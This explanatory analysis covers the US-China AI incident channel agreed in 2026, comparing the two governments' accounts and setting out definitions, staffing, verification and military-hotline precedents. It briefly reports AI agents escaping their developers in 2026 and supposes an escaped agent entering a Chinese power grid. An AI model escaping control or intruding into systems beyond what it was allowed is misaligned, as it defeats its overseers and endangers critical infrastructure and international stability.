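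Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Bessent explained the aims of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

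Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, but the meeting produced no published design for the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that since September the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, but that what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. If that wording is accurate, the channel was still at an early stage.

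In September the two governments promised another exchange on AI in November. Bessent presented the Shenzhen meeting as advancing the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were still due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

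### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

The two governments describe the September agreement in similar terms, but they diverge on other points.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording but says "artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | On risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
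| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents", without a definition | A channel for "AI-related incidents", without a definition |
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control |
| Rules | Trump rejects global regulation | Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks |

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. The United States had announced an agreement that China would not clearly confirm. The name does not matter much, but a similar misunderstanding over what counts as an incident could be dangerous.

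The claim about military decisions needs even more caution. Bessent made it in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and no written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, Xi called for human control of AI in general.

Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then referring to "major" military actions and operations. A drone could not choose a target without human involvement under the first version, but it might be able to under the second if the strike was small. It is also unclear whether either covers hacking.

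A human who approves everything a machine recommends would also satisfy the pledge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if limits are not clearly defined. He added that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war.

The leaders disagree most openly about rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to watch it". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human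 control. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The United States and China can promise to warn each other about AI accidents through an incident channel without agreeing on how companies should build models. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is harder to separate from that disagreement, since shared methods could lead to shared standards.

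### What a working channel needs

Suppose an American developer's AI agent enters a Chinese power company's network. A warning would help only if both governments had settled several matters beforehand.

The United States and China need to agree on what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times. The American proposal to report threats to national security may be too narrow, because a developer could easily decide that an AI agent's brief, harmless entry into a power company was not a threat, while Chinese officials who found the agent might disagree. A definition would be quicker to apply if it covered any entry into certain kinds of system, such as government networks and power grids, whether or not the agent did damage.

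They also need staff at both ends who can act at night and on holidays. On the American side, the developer will often learn of an incident first, while the Treasury leads the talks and other agencies handle hacking. The person who takes the call must be able to reach the developer's engineers and senior officials, and the Chinese counterpart must be able to reach the power company.

A deadline for warnings would help, but it would have to bind companies as well as governments. If Washington promised to warn Beijing within 24 hours of learning of an incident and the developer waited three weeks to tell Washington, the warning would arrive three weeks late even though Washington had kept its promise. No federal law requires developers to report such incidents, so Washington would need to impose a deadline on companies before it could make a reliable promise to China.

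Finally, the Chinese side must be able to check the warning. The Americans could give the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used and the machines it reached, and Chinese investigators could compare these with their own records. A match would confirm which agent had entered the network, but it would not rule out that someone had sent it there on purpose.

The timing of a report could provide some evidence of intent. A spy has little reason to report a break-in that the victim has not noticed, so an early warning is more believable than an explanation offered after discovery. The developer could also stop the agent immediately and hand over the instructions it was given. Beijing might still suspect that these records were forged, and American companies would be reluctant to give them to a rival government.

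Washington would also have reason to hold back details because a full account of how the agent got in could reveal an unpatched flaw to the Chinese government, which already collects such flaws from software makers. The United States could instead send the times and addresses at once and describe the flaw after the software's maker had released a patch. That would leave the Chinese power company exposed for longer, so the two sides would have to agree on this order in advance.

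### The record of earlier military contacts

The American and Chinese militaries have experience with preventing accidents. Under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, their officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Beijing suspended the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The suspension lasted about 20 months, during which relations were especially tense.

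The defence ministries also have a telephone link, agreed in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. The Pentagon said Beijing declined. A hotline is of little use if one side refuses to answer in protest, and either government could do the same with an AI channel.

The maritime talks have some advantages that an AI channel would lack. Both sides can see and track a ship or an aircraft, and they have written rules for encounters. At the latest meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, they reviewed how well each had followed those rules over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two governments have no comparable rules for AI agents, so officials could not easily say whether an agent had done something forbidden.

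Still, regular meetings let officials get to know each other and find problems before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for this approach, saying that the two governments need "a habit of talking". If the same officials met twice a year, they could rehearse a case like the one at the power company and discover, for example, that their definitions did not match.

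A separate military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Korea Times reports that the two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. So internal American disagreement, as well as China's reluctance, is an obstacle to such agreements.

### Chips and distillation

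On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 17 November, China warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

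Two days later, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the chip restrictions. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately and keep them from escalating. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, took his remark as a veiled reference to the rule.

Beijing had good reasons to keep the dispute out of the meeting. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop export controls from escalating further and that Trump was Xi's best option. She advised Chinese officials to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. She also advised them not to reimpose controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, because doing so would wreck the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

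On this account, Beijing has not accepted the chip rule but has kept talking about AI because it hopes to get something from Trump. That hope could fade, as Democrats are pressing for stricter controls on chips and a new Congress takes office in January. If Beijing decided to retaliate, cancelling talks would do it less harm than restricting rare earths, and it has cancelled talks before.

Bessent also connects the two subjects, because his department helped draft the chip rule and he has been the main American spokesman for the AI dialogue. Chinese officials may find it hard to accept reassurances from someone who is restricting their computing power. But he knows what each side wants in both negotiations, and may be able to keep a dispute over chips from ending the talks on incidents.

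If the two governments counted a stolen model as an incident, Washington could use the channel to complain whenever it suspected a Chinese developer of distilling an American one. Beijing rejects accusations of distillation and would probably stop taking the calls seriously. It would be simpler to leave intellectual property to the trade talks and keep the channel for events that could lead to retaliation within hours or days.

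The dispute may also limit the exchange of testing methods. American officials have reason to want Chinese developers to test their models well, since an escaped Chinese agent could enter American systems. But a detailed test for hacking ability reveals what its designers consider possible, so officials who believe China copies American models may prefer to share only general advice.

### Can rivals warn each other without trust?

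Some observers expect little from the talks because the two countries remain rivals. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that diplomacy between the leaders would not change America's decision to compete with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump feels free to allow the talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead.

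Bessent said much the same in May, and this could make American support fragile. If Chinese models catch up, Washington may become less willing to talk just as Chinese agents become more capable of causing serious accidents. Both governments also have a motive to pass off a failed spying operation as an accident. If officials expect such lies, they may dismiss a true warning.

A government can use a warning without trusting the intentions of the government that sent it. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company's computers, Washington wants to avoid retaliation for an attack it did not order, and Beijing wants to know which machines to disconnect. Chinese investigators can verify part of the warning themselves. The two countries' militaries similarly discuss how to avoid collisions at sea while preparing for a possible war with each other.

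For accidents, this second view is more convincing than the first. It does not extend to deliberate intrusions, because neither government will announce its own spying. Even for accidents, the benefits are smaller than they first appear. The best-documented escapes of 2026 involved American developers, so Washington might have to admit more than it learned, at least in the early years. American politicians could also attack any president who reported a company's mistakes to Beijing.

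The talks continued after the chip rule in November, and the maritime officers met in Shanghai while their presidents were in Shenzhen. This is a modest success because neither government has reported using the AI channel in a real case. The interruption after Pelosi's visit suggests that a dispute over Taiwan would threaten the talks much more than one over chips.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they reduce the need for presidents to step into every dispute. So far the arrangement depends heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would always get along while both men were in power. Trump has about two years left in office, so officials have until then to write down the definitions and name the people who will answer the calls.
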